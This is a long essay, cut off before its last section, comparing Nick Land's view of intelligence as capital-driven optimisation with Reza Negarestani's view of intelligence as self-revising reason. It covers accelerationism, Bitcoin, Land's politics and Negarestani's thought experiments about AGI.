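# Reza Negarestani and Nick Land on what intelligence is and whether it must stay human

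## How the dispute arose

Nick Land, an English philosopher born in 1962, and Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher, disagree about what intelligence is and whether it needs human beings. Both deny that intelligence belongs to humans by nature. Land identifies it with a self-reinforcing process of optimisation, driven by capitalism and indifferent to human purposes. Negarestani identifies it with reason, meaning the ability to make claims, justify them and correct them, and he thinks machines could come to share it. The dispute arose within continental philosophy, the European tradition that runs from Kant and Hegel to the French thinkers of the 1970s, but it has concerned artificial intelligence from the start.

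Land lectured at the University of Warwick from 1987 until 1997 or 1998 (accounts differ). There he and the theorist Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU, which mixed French philosophy with cybernetics, science fiction and rave music. He treated capitalism as an inhuman intelligence that was building itself. In 1993 he wrote that what looks to humans like the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ...". The journalist Matthew d'Ancona quotes this line in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. Land later moved to Shanghai, and in the 2010s he wrote the blog Xenosystems, which made him a leading author of the anti-democratic current called neoreaction.

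Negarestani made his name with *Cyclonopedia* (2008), which is part philosophy and part horror novel. Vincent Le's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), a long review article that takes Land's side, describes the book as the work of a young author under Land's influence. Over the next ten years, Negarestani drew on other philosophers. From Wilfrid Sellars he took the "space of reasons", the practice in which people justify, challenge and correct claims. From Robert Brandom he took an account of meaning based on the commitments speakers take on, and from Hegel the idea that a community achieves mind through its history. All three ideas concern norms, the standards by which a claim or action can be correct or incorrect rather than merely happen.

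### Humanism, antihumanism, inhumanism

Essentialist humanism is the view that humans have a fixed nature that gives them a special rank. For example, someone is an essentialist humanist if they say that no machine could ever deserve a hearing in court, however well it argued, because it was not born of human parents.

Antihumanism rejects that rank. Someone is an antihumanist if, for example, they expect machines to replace humanity and think it merely parochial to object that the machines will not care about us. In Land's version, human thought and purposes are a passing stage that a non-human process will discard.

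Negarestani's position, rationalist inhumanism, is that being human means being committed to reason, and that the consequences of this commitment keep revising what "human" means. Suppose the men of a town council promise a say in its affairs to anyone who can give reasons, but have only men in mind. If a woman then gives reasons, the councillors must either break their promise or widen their idea of who counts. A machine that could really argue its case would put their descendants in the same position.

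In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, published by Triple Ampersand in December 2025, Negarestani sharpens the contrast by arguing that humanists worship a fixed portrait of the human while antihumanists vandalise it. Both, he writes, take the portrait to be accurate. This is as much an argument against Land as a definition, and Land's defenders do not accept it.

Negarestani and Land agree that human biology does not set the limit of thought. In an early essay, "Circuitries", which Le quotes, Land called it superstitious to expect human dominion over culture to last even for centuries, and predicted that thinking would migrate into machines. Negarestani writes that the human is "not biologically owned" but is a transferable right, which anything able to enter the space of judgment could acquire. They disagree about where the inhuman comes from. Land thinks it arrives from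 outside and displaces people, whereas Negarestani locates it in people's own power to revise what they are and what they think.

### Accelerationism

Negarestani and Land both figure in the arguments about accelerationism, a family of views holding that people should intensify or redirect the technological and social forces that capitalism has released, rather than hold them back. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word as a criticism. Williams (2013) explains in *Escape Velocities* that Noys was referring to certain French thinkers of the 1970s. Marx had said that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself, and these thinkers answered that one should crash through the barrier by radicalising capitalism.

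Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari supplied accelerationism's slogan when they asked whether the revolutionary path might be to "accelerate the process" of the market instead of withdrawing from it. They argued that capitalism dissolves inherited codes and taboos, which they called deterritorialisation, but also brings back states, nations and families, and they ended by advising caution. Land dropped that caution in his writing of the 1990s, which treats capitalism as the true agent of history, left-wing politics as an obstruction, and the human being as ultimately a drag on an intelligence that is assembling itself across the planet. He has never claimed to be a faithful reader of Deleuze and Guattari. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, he tells Vincent Lê that they have no authority for him at all, and that he loves them only in so far as they are accelerationists.

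A left-wing version followed in 2013, when Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". They held that capitalism had stopped driving technology forward and now confined it to narrow and often fruitless ends. Williams complained the same year that consumer gadgets were improving only marginally while politics stagnated. The two proposed taking over the existing platforms of finance, production and logistics and putting them to collective use. They also charged Land with confusing speed and acceleration. They argued that capitalism may move fast, but only within fixed parameters, because its goal is always accumulation for its own sake, whereas real acceleration would change those parameters. *Notes on Blacceleration*, published in e-flux, treats this distinction as the dividing line between a right and a left camp.

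Land's interview with Lê shows that the disagreement is not quite the usual one between right and left. He speaks warmly of a group of communists who want to push the market onward until it has made human labour obsolete. He doubts that this will lead to free time for all, as they expect, but he calls them brothers because they want to go in the same direction. He cannot accept Srnicek and Williams's position because they want to steer that process.

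Negarestani had by then begun to criticise Land on technical grounds. According to Williams, he drew on the philosopher of science Giuseppe Longo to argue that computation is too coarse to produce the runaway future Land foresees, which rests on computation that amplifies itself. Computers work in separate steps and round off quantities, while many natural processes are continuous, and in some of them an infinitesimal difference at the start produces a vast difference later. This is not a strong objection. It may show that no computer can track the weather exactly, but self-improvement needs each step to make the next one easier, and that doesn't require a perfect model of nature. Negarestani's later criticisms do not depend on this objection.

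In 2014 Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian collected accelerationist writing in *#Accelerate*. The book included Land's "Teleoplexy", named after his word for a self-reinforcing process in which means become ends, and Negarestani's "The Labor of the Inhuman", which set out his view of the human as a revisable commitment. According to *Missing subject accelerationism*, the editors' introduction cast Negarestani and the philosopher Ray Brassier as the conceptual think tank of the left manifesto. However, *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* finds an echo of Land in Negarestani's essay, in its scorn for a "kitsch Marxism" that consumes norms.

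Land's vocabulary has since spread well beyond philosophy. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a Silicon Valley movement that favours fast and unconstrained technological development, above all in AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists among the movement's main arguments the proposal to place intelligence and energy use in a positive feedback loop and drive both to infinity. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote a manifesto praising what he called the "techno-capital machine", as Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* records. He counts Land among his "patron saints", according to Sobchak's October 2025 interview, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*. Breland, however, writes in *Merchants of Death* that although the movement's origins trace back to Land, its current proponents keep their distance from him.

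Land's politics are not the only thing that separates him from effective accelerationism (e/acc). Its supporters have adopted his idea of feedback loops, and they argue that growth will solve human problems. Land, however, wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and he told Sobchak that the present acceleration is not progress at all.

### Land's politics

Neoreaction rejects democracy and equality and embraces autocratic rule, according to a sociology abstract from the Australian National University. Land's long essay "The Dark Enlightenment" is one of its founding texts. His chief ally was the software developer Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. They called universities, the media, non-profit organisations and the permanent bureaucracy "the Cathedral". According to d'Ancona, Land objected that these institutions obstructed the approach of a "techno-commercial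 Singularity". To that extent his politics follows from his philosophy, since he sees capitalism as intelligence in the making and therefore thinks that anything that slows capitalism also slows intelligence.

Yarvin's idea of sovereign property mattered to Land for the same reason. Ordinary property exists by permission of a state, which can withdraw it. An owner of sovereign property could defend it and so would need nobody's permission. Yarvin's model was a state run as a corporation. Land told Lê that any theory of capitalism as a historical reality has to explain how capital secures itself politically, and he thinks Yarvin's question about this is more important than Yarvin's answer.

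No account of intelligence as optimisation requires Land's views on race. d'Ancona describes him as committed to "race realism", including the claim that ethnic groups differ in their average traits, and as rejecting the post-war ethical order on that basis. On immigration, Land told Sobchak that he is "a demographic-reconstruction alarmist because I like liberalism". By liberalism he means an English tradition of trust and procedure that he thinks mass migration will destroy. e-flux's *Why is Nick Land still embraced by segments of the British art* quotes his term "hyper-racism", calls his thought eugenic and says that the racism and the philosophy were never separable. That last claim is hard to reconcile with an early essay on Kant in which, according to Verso Books' *On Nick Land*, he attacked xenophobia, nationalism and a regime of "global apartheid".

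Land taught courses at the New Centre for Research & Practice, an online school for philosophy and the arts where Negarestani also teaches. The school ended the relationship in March 2017 over several tweets that year in which Land expressed intolerant opinions about Muslims and immigrants, according to a contributor note, Triple Ampersand's *Nick land*. The note does not mention a separate dispute that month, discussed in ArtReview's *The strange case of the alt-right gallery* (2017), over a gallery that had invited far-right speakers, including Land. The New Centre has continued to teach his work, including in *The Trial of Nick Land*, an eight-session course in which the students deliver the verdict.

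### The exchange

The earliest document in the exchange is *Other Endings* (Land, 2024), an admiring preface that Land wrote for *Cyclonopedia*. It did not appear with the book, and the online journal Triple Ampersand first published it, from an archive, in May 2024. Land praises Negarestani for his indifference to playing the exotic outsider that Western readers might want him to be. He also tries out the thesis, which he calls grotesquely reductive, that Islam is to Negarestani what Marxism was to the French writer Georges Bataille. He means a system so complete that it seems to have anticipated everything, which the writer accepts only to ask what lies beyond it.

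By 2015 Negarestani's view was being discussed as a rival to Land's in Land's own seminar at the New Centre. The seminar that year imagined a global agency charged with protecting humanity from AI, and it questioned Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Notes on the seminar, bbnotes' *Anthropol*, record a discussion of two ways in which superintelligence might arise. Humanity is the target of a threat in Land's framework, whereas in Negarestani's it is the platform on which superintelligence develops from the logic of human reason and language. The notes also attribute to Negarestani the objection that antihumanists need a stable, half-theological idea of the human in order to have something to humiliate. They are unsigned and do not say who raised the point, so they are good evidence that the class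 discussed the rivalry, but not of what Land said about it.

Negarestani worked out his theory of mind in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). At the New York launch, recorded in Negarestani and Mackay's *Reengineering Philosophy*, his editor said that the book begins from the question of what it would mean to speak philosophically of an artificial general intelligence, a machine whose capacities at least equal human ones. Negarestani never names Land in the book, but Le takes Land to be its chief target because Negarestani attacks antihumanism, nihilism and the idea of a posthuman superintelligence beyond all comprehension, positions he had once held himself. The inference is reasonable up to a point, but Le probably overstates the book's focus on Land. Negarestani also takes issue with Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher David Roden, and Le reads even the book's criticisms of Kant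 as covert criticisms of Land.

Le based his defence on drafts of *Crypto-Current*, a study of bitcoin that Land had begun to post in December 2018. Land did not directly answer the book in these drafts, so Le himself chose which of Land's positions to use in reply to each of Negarestani's objections. He concluded that antihumanism survives all of the objections.

Negarestani attacked Land by name on 26 December 2025. Land was then more prominent than he had been for years. He had debated the Russian nationalist Aleksandr Dugin in October, and a guest on Tucker Carlson's podcast had spent much of an episode discussing him. Negarestani had been asked to restate "The Labor of the Inhuman" in opposition to Land, and he warned his audience that he would not be polite. Much of what he wrote in Triple Ampersand concerns Land's admirers, and some of it is plain abuse. He also turns the old preface's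 line about Islam back on Land, writing that Islam is to Land what the Cthulhu cult was to the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft.

Negarestani's philosophical charge is that Land treats selection, which settles what survives or wins, as if it were justification, which concerns what someone can defend with reasons. On Land's view, he argues, whatever prevails counts as right because it has prevailed, and Le's article repeats the mistake when it leaves the verdict to time. Whether the charge against Land is fair depends on what Land takes intelligence to be.

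## Land: intelligence as optimisation driven by capital

Land first worked out his idea of intelligence in "Circuitries", a 1992 essay reprinted in his collected writings, *Fanged Noumena*. The essay compares thought with labour. When capitalism moved work into cities and factories, it also detached skills from the people who had them, so that weaving, once a weaver's skill, became something a loom did. Land expects thinking to move into machines in the same way. "Human brains are to thinking what mediaeval villages were to engineering," he writes, meaning that they are cramped places where the experiments happened to begin.

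To explain what intelligence is, Land turns to cybernetics, the study of systems whose outputs return to them as inputs. In negative feedback the returning signal cancels a change, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a warm room. In positive feedback it amplifies the change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl. Engineers have usually treated positive feedback as a fault that ends in breakdown. Land thinks they have confused short-range runaways with long-range ones. A short-range runaway, such as the howl, produces more of the same until it hits a limit, while a long-range runaway redesigns itself as it grows, so that what survives is always different from what began. One of his examples of the long-range kind is the "dissipative structures" studied by the chemist Ilya Prigogine, ordered patterns that maintain themselves by using up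 energy. Land's later account of capitalism only works if capitalism is a long-range runaway.

### How means become ends

In *Teleoplexy*, Land starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's observation that people often produce more by using slower, less direct methods. A fisherman who stops fishing for a week to weave a net eats less that week but more afterwards. Capital accumulation repeats this process without end. A chip maker spends its profits on better equipment and so makes better chips. Engineers use those chips to design still better equipment, and profits rise again. Land concludes that once this cycle has started, technology and economics are hardly separate, and he calls the combination "techonomic".

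A fisherman weaves a net in order to eat, so the net is a means and the meal is the end. But a firm facing competition has to keep improving its equipment to stay in business, and so do its suppliers and rivals. If enough firms are in this position, improving the means of production becomes what the whole system does, whatever anyone originally wanted from it. Critics have long complained that capitalism reverses the proper order of means and ends. Land agrees that it does, but does not object. He calls this process teleoplexy and declares it "indistinguishable from intelligence".

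He gives little argument for that last step, but a reader can reconstruct one. Firms try out thousands of methods. Losses weed out many of them and profits spread others, including some that are better ways of finding methods. The system therefore solves problems, learns from the results and gets better at learning, all without supervision. If intelligence just is this ability, then the loop has it in the same sense as a person or a computer program does. Land describes intelligence as an intensive magnitude, like speed or temperature. Such quantities have degrees but do not add up. Combining two cups of water at forty degrees gives more water at the same temperature. Similarly, two economies of low intelligence side by side would not make a highly intelligent one.

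Whether the market is intelligent depends largely on how intelligence is defined. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires understanding will say that the market only behaves as if it had a purpose. Land anticipates this objection but is not troubled by it, since he calls teleoplexy both an emergent purpose and a simulation of purpose. He is entitled to define intelligence by what a system can do, as many AI researchers do, but he cannot then assume that a system that meets this definition also has the other qualities we admire in intelligent people.

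### Prices as a measure

Land suggests price as a measure of intelligence. He says that markets select for "absolute but obscure improvement", which shows up in productivity, competitiveness and the value of capital assets. He admits that this improvement is hard to infer from prices. A factory's price may rise because the factory has improved or because money has lost value. Prices also include guesses about the future, so a company with no product can command a great deal of labour and equipment because of what it may sell later. Traders also change prices by acting on their valuations, so they are part of the system they are trying to value.

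Land answers this last difficulty by leaving the measurement to computerised financial markets, whose purpose, he writes, is in the end self-measurement. He imagines a price system that comes to price its own development correctly and therefore directs capital into automation, self-replication and self-improvement until an intelligence explosion follows.

*Teleoplexy* is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Land concedes that explosions are dangerous and that only the rarest of them last. He also accepts that states or large corporations could abort the process, perhaps in the name of "friendly AI", and that research might refute his expectation. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of capital in Land's philosophy, sets the climate crisis against his vision of a technological singularity. This seems the right test of the theory, because an economy that wrecked the conditions it runs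 on would turn out to have been a short-range runaway, and its prices might well have kept rising until shortly before the end.

### Bitcoin as a judge

Bitcoin is Land's most developed example of a mechanism that thinks. He analyses it in the *Crypto-Current* drafts, which Le used in his defence. An extract published in a journal as *Crypto-Current, An Introduction to Bitcoin and Philosophy* opens with the 2008 email in which the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto announced an electronic cash system "with no trusted third party".

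Nakamoto had to solve the problem of double-spending, which banknotes avoid because each can be in only one place at a time. Anyone can copy a computer file, so if a digital coin were simply a file, Ana could send the same coin to a baker and a bookseller, and each would think they had been paid. The usual remedy is a bank that keeps the accounts and refuses the second payment, but then everyone has to trust the bank.

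Bitcoin replaces the bank with a competition between computers called miners. Ana signs her payment with a secret key and sends it to the network. The miners gather recent payments into a block and try to be the first to solve a puzzle attached to it. In this system, known as proof of work, they can solve the puzzle only by trial and error, which uses electricity, but anyone can check a solution at once. The winner adds the block to the shared ledger and earns new coins. Each block also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can alter an old block without redoing the puzzles for every block since.

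Suppose the payment to the baker gets into the ledger first. The other computers will reject the payment to the bookseller because the coin is already spent. Ana could try to build a rival version of the ledger in which the bookseller gets the money, but the software follows whichever version has the most work behind it. She would have to outpace all the other miners combined, and her chances shrink with each new block. As Land writes, "No moves that are possible are forbidden." The system relies instead on honest mining usually being more profitable for someone with that much computing power.

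Land concludes from this that no higher tribunal could exist for Bitcoin: "It is now known what happened, without argument." A bank's decision, by contrast, can be appealed, and so can a court's, up to the highest court. He connects this with Immanuel Kant, who accused earlier philosophers of treating the conditions that make objects knowable as if they were further objects. Land thinks that people who rely on a bank make a similar mistake. They confuse keeping honest accounts, which the whole system does, with one institution inside it. Because Bitcoin keeps honest accounts without that institution, Land regards it as a piece of philosophical criticism that a machine carries out, where philosophers had only talked about it.

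Land infers that a mechanism can decide a question better than debate can. A debate ends when people agree or get tired, and a powerful loser can ignore the outcome. Bitcoin gets strangers who distrust each other to accept a binding result without asking them to agree on it beforehand. Land is right that this achievement should interest philosophers. He then generalises much further, arguing that money thinks, and out-thinks us, because prices coordinated trade long before economists had theories of trade. He sees no principled ground for separating money from general intelligence, and he suggests that only moral indignation makes people expect to find one.

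Even as a record, the ledger is a little less final than Land makes it sound. Its entries are very probably permanent, but not certainly, because a group controlling most of the computing power could rewrite recent ones.

### Why Land does not regret the loss of the human

In "Circuitries," Land writes, "Humanity recedes like a loathsome dream," and he thinks it stupid to suppose that anyone can stop this. He gives roughly two reasons for not minding.

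One of Land's arguments is that regret over human displacement gives an unearned privilege to whatever already exists. *Teleoplexy* gives the example of the question "Which kind of future do we want?", which makes present people the end that everything later must serve, even though it sounds open-minded. Existing institutions, habits and species have defenders, which their possible replacements lack. On this view, the objection to human displacement is a form of inertia, like a thermostat's resistance to a change in the weather.

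The other reason is that nobody is in a position to judge. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, worried about the moral position of the scientists who created it. Land quotes this worry to mock it. He replies that people inside the circuits "no longer judge at all" and simply function as parts.

Neither reason is enough. Finding a motive behind an objection does not answer it, because a tenant has an interest in not being evicted even when the eviction is unjust. The process may be unstoppable, but people reasonably mourn deaths they could not have prevented. The claim that nobody judges any more conflicts with Land's own work, which contains many judgments, including that brains are cramped and parochial. He may well be right that machines will think better than we do, but someone could accept that forecast and still regret it.

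### Whether capital really leaves the human behind

Negarestani first criticised this view at length in *Drafting the Inhuman*, while he was still close to Land. He acknowledges a large debt to Land's "original contributions" and then asks whether capitalism breaks with the human at all.

The essay concerns Land's work in the early 1990s, when he based his account of capitalism on Sigmund Freud's death drive. Freud speculated that living things arose from inorganic matter through a kind of shock and that they tend to return to it, so that life is a detour on the way back. Land took this as a model for capitalism, which builds increasingly complicated structures on its way to dissolving everything, including us. He didn't find this sad, and wrote that desire is no more problematic than "a river's search for the sea".

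Negarestani points out that in this model an organism also uses its detour to stay alive, by storing energy, protecting itself and growing more complex. Capitalism does something similar when it accumulates. Land's capitalism therefore serves human interests even though it is supposed to abolish them. Negarestani suspects that the prospect of abolishing human interests helps to promote the capitalism that serves them. If capitalism is as inevitable as the death of the stars, there is no point in resisting it, and joining in can even feel like liberation.

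Negarestani's main argument builds on Freud's remark that an organism wants to die only in its own way. The organism's need to preserve itself determines which ways of dying are open to it. If capitalism follows one of these ways, then human self-preservation shapes even capitalism's destruction of the human. Negarestani calls the control that an organism's own way of dying has over its life "necrocracy". *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* similarly finds contradictions in Land's account that give reason to doubt capital's break with human subjectivity.

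This argument has less force against *Teleoplexy*, which does not use the death drive, but a simpler version still applies. Market prices depend on what buyers will pay, and the buyers at the end of most supply chains are people who want food, houses and entertainment. As long as that is so, the loop improves its means partly by serving human ends. Land can answer that this is temporary, and that firms and machines might one day trade mainly with one another. That is possible, but it is a prediction about a future economy rather than a description of what capitalism already is.

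### Selection and justification

By 2025 Negarestani had stopped arguing within Land's framework. In his Triple Ampersand essay, he uses price as part of his argument that Land mistakes selection for justification. Price, he writes, "is a signal, not a reason". It reflects the outcome of many transactions under particular conditions of scarcity, power and ignorance. If the rent on a flat doubles, a landlord learns that someone will pay more, but the increase does not show that the flat has improved or that the tenant ought to leave. People need standards for what counts as an improvement or a harm to draw either conclusion, and the rent does not supply them.

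Negarestani also uses Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini's *What Darwin Got Wrong* to argue that being selected is different from being selected *for* something. An airline might survive a price war with both clever scheduling software and government loans. Its survival does not show which of these saved it. To find out, one would have to ask whether it would have survived without the software, or without the loans. Land infers that markets select for intelligence from the fact that capable firms and technologies win. Negarestani replies that some traits merely accompany the ones that caused the success, and that Land never makes the comparison needed to distinguish them.

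Negarestani also borrows the Russian thinker Alexander Bogdanov's idea that selection depends on its environment, which people can rebuild. A change in patent law or bank regulation changes which firms survive, but presumably not which firms are right. Land later remarked that capitalism is in operation when there is nothing to discuss, and Negarestani quotes this as evidence that Land wants to close off this kind of question.

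Le draws on Land to argue that it is unfair to say Land worships whoever is on top, because markets keep destroying their own results. A firm that dominates one decade can be bankrupt the next, and this process tests its own products more ruthlessly than a committee would. As Land writes in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, "The process is the critique, feeding back into itself, as it escalates." Le also argues that human discretion lets in error and bias. He thinks philosophers who insist that every question must come before a community of reasoners are protecting that community's prejudices.

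The point about bias is the better of the two. Orchestras that audition players behind a screen have good reason to limit the judges' discretion. But people first had to decide that the screen should hide faces and let sound through, and they decided this because they had reasons to think sound was what mattered. The self-destruction of markets does show that markets correct some mistakes, but they correct them all by one test, which is whether somebody can make a profit from the thing. A bankruptcy removes a firm without establishing whether profit was a good test of it.

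Land could still reply that he only describes the process and does not recommend it. "Improvement" would then mean only greater capability. That position is consistent, and much of Negarestani's criticism would not apply to it. But Land would lose his grounds for scorning people who want to slow the process down, since a description of where the process is going gives nobody a reason to help it get there.

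### What Bitcoin can settle

Bitcoin ought to be Land's best case, because a mechanism visibly replaces a referee, but people chose the mechanism's rules. Nakamoto set the limit of 21 million coins, the interval of about ten minutes between blocks, and the rule that the version of the ledger with the most work wins. Proof of work settles conflicts between two versions only after everyone concerned has adopted software that applies this rule.

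The Block-Size War, which Land ranks among the most important conflicts of the age, shows what happens when Bitcoin users disagree about the software. From about 2015, users, miners and developers argued over whether to let each block hold more payments. Larger blocks would make the system cheaper to use, but would also make it harder for ordinary people to run a full copy and check it. The ledger could not be used to settle the dispute, because each side could produce one that was valid by its own rules. In 2017, after years of argument, the dissenters left and set up a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash. Land could fairly point out that argument did not settle the dispute either, and that the market then put a far higher value on the original coin. This supports his view that exit sometimes works where discussion fails. It does not show that small blocks were the better design, and the people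 who chose between the two had reasons that they could state and others could dispute.

The ledger establishes only that a payment signed with Ana's key came before another payment of the same coin. It would look the same if a thief had copied her key. It doesn't record whether the baker delivered the bread or whether the bread was any good. Double-spending suits a mechanism unusually well because, for most purposes, getting everyone to accept the same payment matters more than which of the two conflicting payments they accept. Few of the questions people argue about are like that. A court that convicted whichever of two suspects lost a race would also reach a binding decision without discussion, but it would often convict the wrong person.

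## Negarestani: intelligence as reason that revises itself

Land looks for mechanisms that settle questions without argument, whereas Negarestani starts from what people do when they argue. He thinks the ability to argue is what makes someone human in the sense that matters. Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, distinguishes sapience, the ability to use concepts and answer for one's claims, from sentience, the ability to sense and respond. A dog that smells smoke and runs is sentient, but a person who shouts "Fire!" has made a claim. If somebody was only burning toast, the others can tell her she was wrong.

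Negarestani also describes this as the difference between merely being subject to a law and acknowledging it. A falling stone is merely subject to the law of gravity. A driver who stops at a red light knows that there is a rule, and she could break it or argue for changing it. This difference depends on what a creature can do, whatever it is made of, so the definition does not exclude machines.

### How a commitment changes the idea of the human

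Negarestani's argument depends on his view that a commitment is empty unless the person who makes it works out what else it commits them to. Suppose a town resolves to punish only the guilty. It then has to hear evidence, and to free prisoners when new evidence clears them, however unpopular they are. If somebody later shows that young children cannot foresee the results of their actions, the town has to stop punishing them, and its idea of guilt now includes a state of mind as well as a deed. Nobody chose this result when the town made its resolution, but people who reject it are no longer keeping the resolution.

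Negarestani applies the same reasoning to the word "human". If being human means giving and asking for reasons, then a commitment to humanity is a commitment to reasoning well, which includes criticising one's own standards. These standards include the current idea of what a human is, so anyone who takes the commitment seriously must let good reasons change that idea. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, Negarestani (2014) compares the old idea to Michel Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. He admits that after enough revision it may no longer be useful to call what remains "human".

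Nobody can calculate the outcome in advance. In ordinary reasoning, a new premise often cancels an old conclusion, which never happens in a deductive proof. If a witness places a man at the scene of a crime, for example, the police can no longer be sure he was there once they learn that he has a twin. Negarestani thinks that commitments develop this way.

He also holds that only reason can assess reason, because anyone who criticises a piece of reasoning has to offer reasons. But he distinguishes norms from conventions, so a standard is not correct just because a society accepts it. He complains about Marxist critics who answer every proposal with "who decides?" They would need a better standard to judge the one proposed, and he thinks they never produce one.

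Negarestani sounds like Land when he writes that reason's main objective is to maintain and enhance itself, and that humans have no hold over its programme of revision. Land could say almost the same of capital. But for Negarestani, somebody has to be able to defend each change to somebody else. This is an imperfect safeguard, since a long series of plausible steps can still lead to a mistake. In his 2025 essay for Triple Ampersand, he concedes that a creature able to revise its beliefs can produce better errors as easily as better truths. His remedy is to expose claims to counterarguments and to have other people repeat the experiments.

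### Whether antihumanism is humanism upside down

Negarestani's charge that antihumanists share the humanists' fixed portrait of the human goes back to his 2014 essay, where he argues that religion taught people to confuse human significance with human glory. Humanists honour humans for their special place in the world, while antihumanists find no such place and conclude that humans do not matter. For example, someone might say that human thought is unimportant because the earth is a speck circling an ordinary star. This follows only if being at the centre of the universe would have made human thought important. Negarestani therefore puts antihumanism "in the same theological boat" as the humanism it wants to destroy.

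In *Intelligence and Spirit* he adds that antihumanists mistake the present limits of human understanding for permanent ones, and so imagine that anything better must lie entirely beyond us. He would rather identify a particular limit and find a way past it, as astronomers did when they built detectors for X-rays, which nobody can see. He makes a similar argument about extinction. He accepts that all life will end, but denies that this has any bearing on what we ought to think, since a valid proof will still be valid after the sun dies.

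TripleAmpersand Journal's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) sides with Negarestani, arguing that Land's idea of the inhuman still depends on a fixed image of the human and even strengthens it. Le disagrees, pointing out that Land can accept that human nature changes, and even that humans are essentially reasoners who live by language, and still expect something better to replace them.

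Le seems right about this. Land's comparison of human brains to mediaeval villages requires only that machines will improve faster than people do, not that people never improve. Negarestani's charge works better against anyone who argues that humans are worthless because they are small or mortal.

### Kanzi learns to speak

*Intelligence and Spirit* is about what any mind would need, human or not. Negarestani proposes that we treat ourselves as a rough model of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to separate what general intelligence requires from what humans merely happen to have. *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI* allows the AGI to be a group of agents as well as a single machine.

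Negarestani thinks our sense of time is one of the things we may merely happen to have. We find it natural that the universe was once highly ordered, so we ask only why disorder increases. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann realized that the ordered past is the strange part once we question our habit of looking from past to future.

The book's main thought experiment begins with a simple automaton that has sensors, a memory and a few built-in goals, such as self-preservation, but no concepts. In a scene borrowed from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, it senses a fuzzy grey shape, a monkey, coming out from behind a bush and approaching a black slab. The automaton can follow the movement and anticipate what comes next, but it does not know that there is a monkey or that it is watching one.

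Negarestani names this automaton Kanzi and gives it a device for making sounds. He adds two automata, Sue and Matata, who can already speak. They make a certain sound when the grey shape goes behind the slab, and Kanzi learns to connect the sound with the event. Their reports sometimes conflict with what Kanzi senses. For example, the shape may vanish from Kanzi's view while Sue, on the other side of the slab, reports that it is still there. To make sense of this, Kanzi has to distinguish how things seem from how they are, and to think that it would see the shape if it were standing where Sue is. This leads Kanzi to treat its own view as one among several, and so to acquire an idea of itself.

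Kanzi does not yet have a language. Many animals give an alarm call when a predator appears, but a simple call does not convey which predator it is or where it is. Kanzi has to divide its continuous noise into separate sounds it can recombine. Then it can report that the grey thing was by the bush and is now by the slab.

It also has to know what follows from its words, an idea Negarestani takes from Brandom. Someone who calls a ball red may also call it coloured, but may not call it green. A sorting machine that plays a recording of the word "red" whenever red paint passes its sensor doesn't know this, so it means nothing by the word, however accurate it is. Other speakers can change what follows. If Sue objects that the colour is really red mixed with blue, and Kanzi accepts this, Kanzi must call it purple and draw different conclusions.

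Negarestani concludes that general intelligence requires language and a community of speakers. According to the overview *Reza Negarestani’s Intelligence & Spirit*, he holds that people think in language as well as communicate with it.

In an excerpt published by Urbanomic, Negarestani admits to a "sleight of hand" in this story, because Sue and Matata are already general intelligences. The story explains how a newcomer joins a community of speakers but not how such a community could begin. He therefore adds a model in which automata that cannot speak gradually settle on a small stock of distinct sounds. The sounds mean nothing at first, but the automata can later combine them. This explains the origin of the sounds better than the origin of the norms, since songbirds also share a stock of sounds but do not correct each other's claims.

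It is also unclear whether Kanzi needs the others. It could roll round the slab, find the grey shape there, and stop expecting things to vanish whenever something blocks its view. Negarestani would presumably reply that Kanzi has then changed an expectation without judging the old one mistaken. That may be a real difference, but the story does not show that a machine which only improved its expectations could not do most of what people hope or fear an AGI will do.

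### Why prediction might not be enough

Negarestani criticises Bostrom and Yudkowsky for picturing superintelligence as an ideal predictor that gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it as evidence comes in. He objects that this relies entirely on induction, which draws conclusions about new cases from past ones, and David Hume showed that past regularities never guarantee future ones.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem worse. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", where "grue" means green if first examined before 2050 and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, yet they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2051. Negarestani adds Bertrand Russell's puzzle that the universe might have begun five minutes ago, complete with false memories, so a pure predictor can only assume that its own records are accurate.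 Preferring the simplest hypothesis does not solve the problem either, because a false theory can be simpler than the true one. Negarestani concludes that a general intelligence must combine several methods of inquiry.

These puzzles show that no predictor can guarantee its own success, but neither can a community of reasoners. Philosophers have discussed Hume's problem for centuries without solving it, and they still count as intelligent. Goodman's puzzle is more useful to Negarestani because it shows that a system needs some way of sorting the world before it can learn from data. But people probably got their way of sorting partly from evolution, and a machine could get one from its design.

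Negarestani has another objection, which doesn't depend on induction. Stories about superintelligence usually assume that the machine will have goals, evaluate them, improve itself and plot against people. He argues that all of these require self-knowledge, which in his view requires language and a community, so nobody should assume that more computing power will automatically produce them. He also mocks people who describe superintelligence only as unlike us, comparing them to theologians who describe God only by what God is not. He has a point, because if nobody can say anything definite about such a mind, it is hard to see why anyone should call it a mind.

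### Which machines would count

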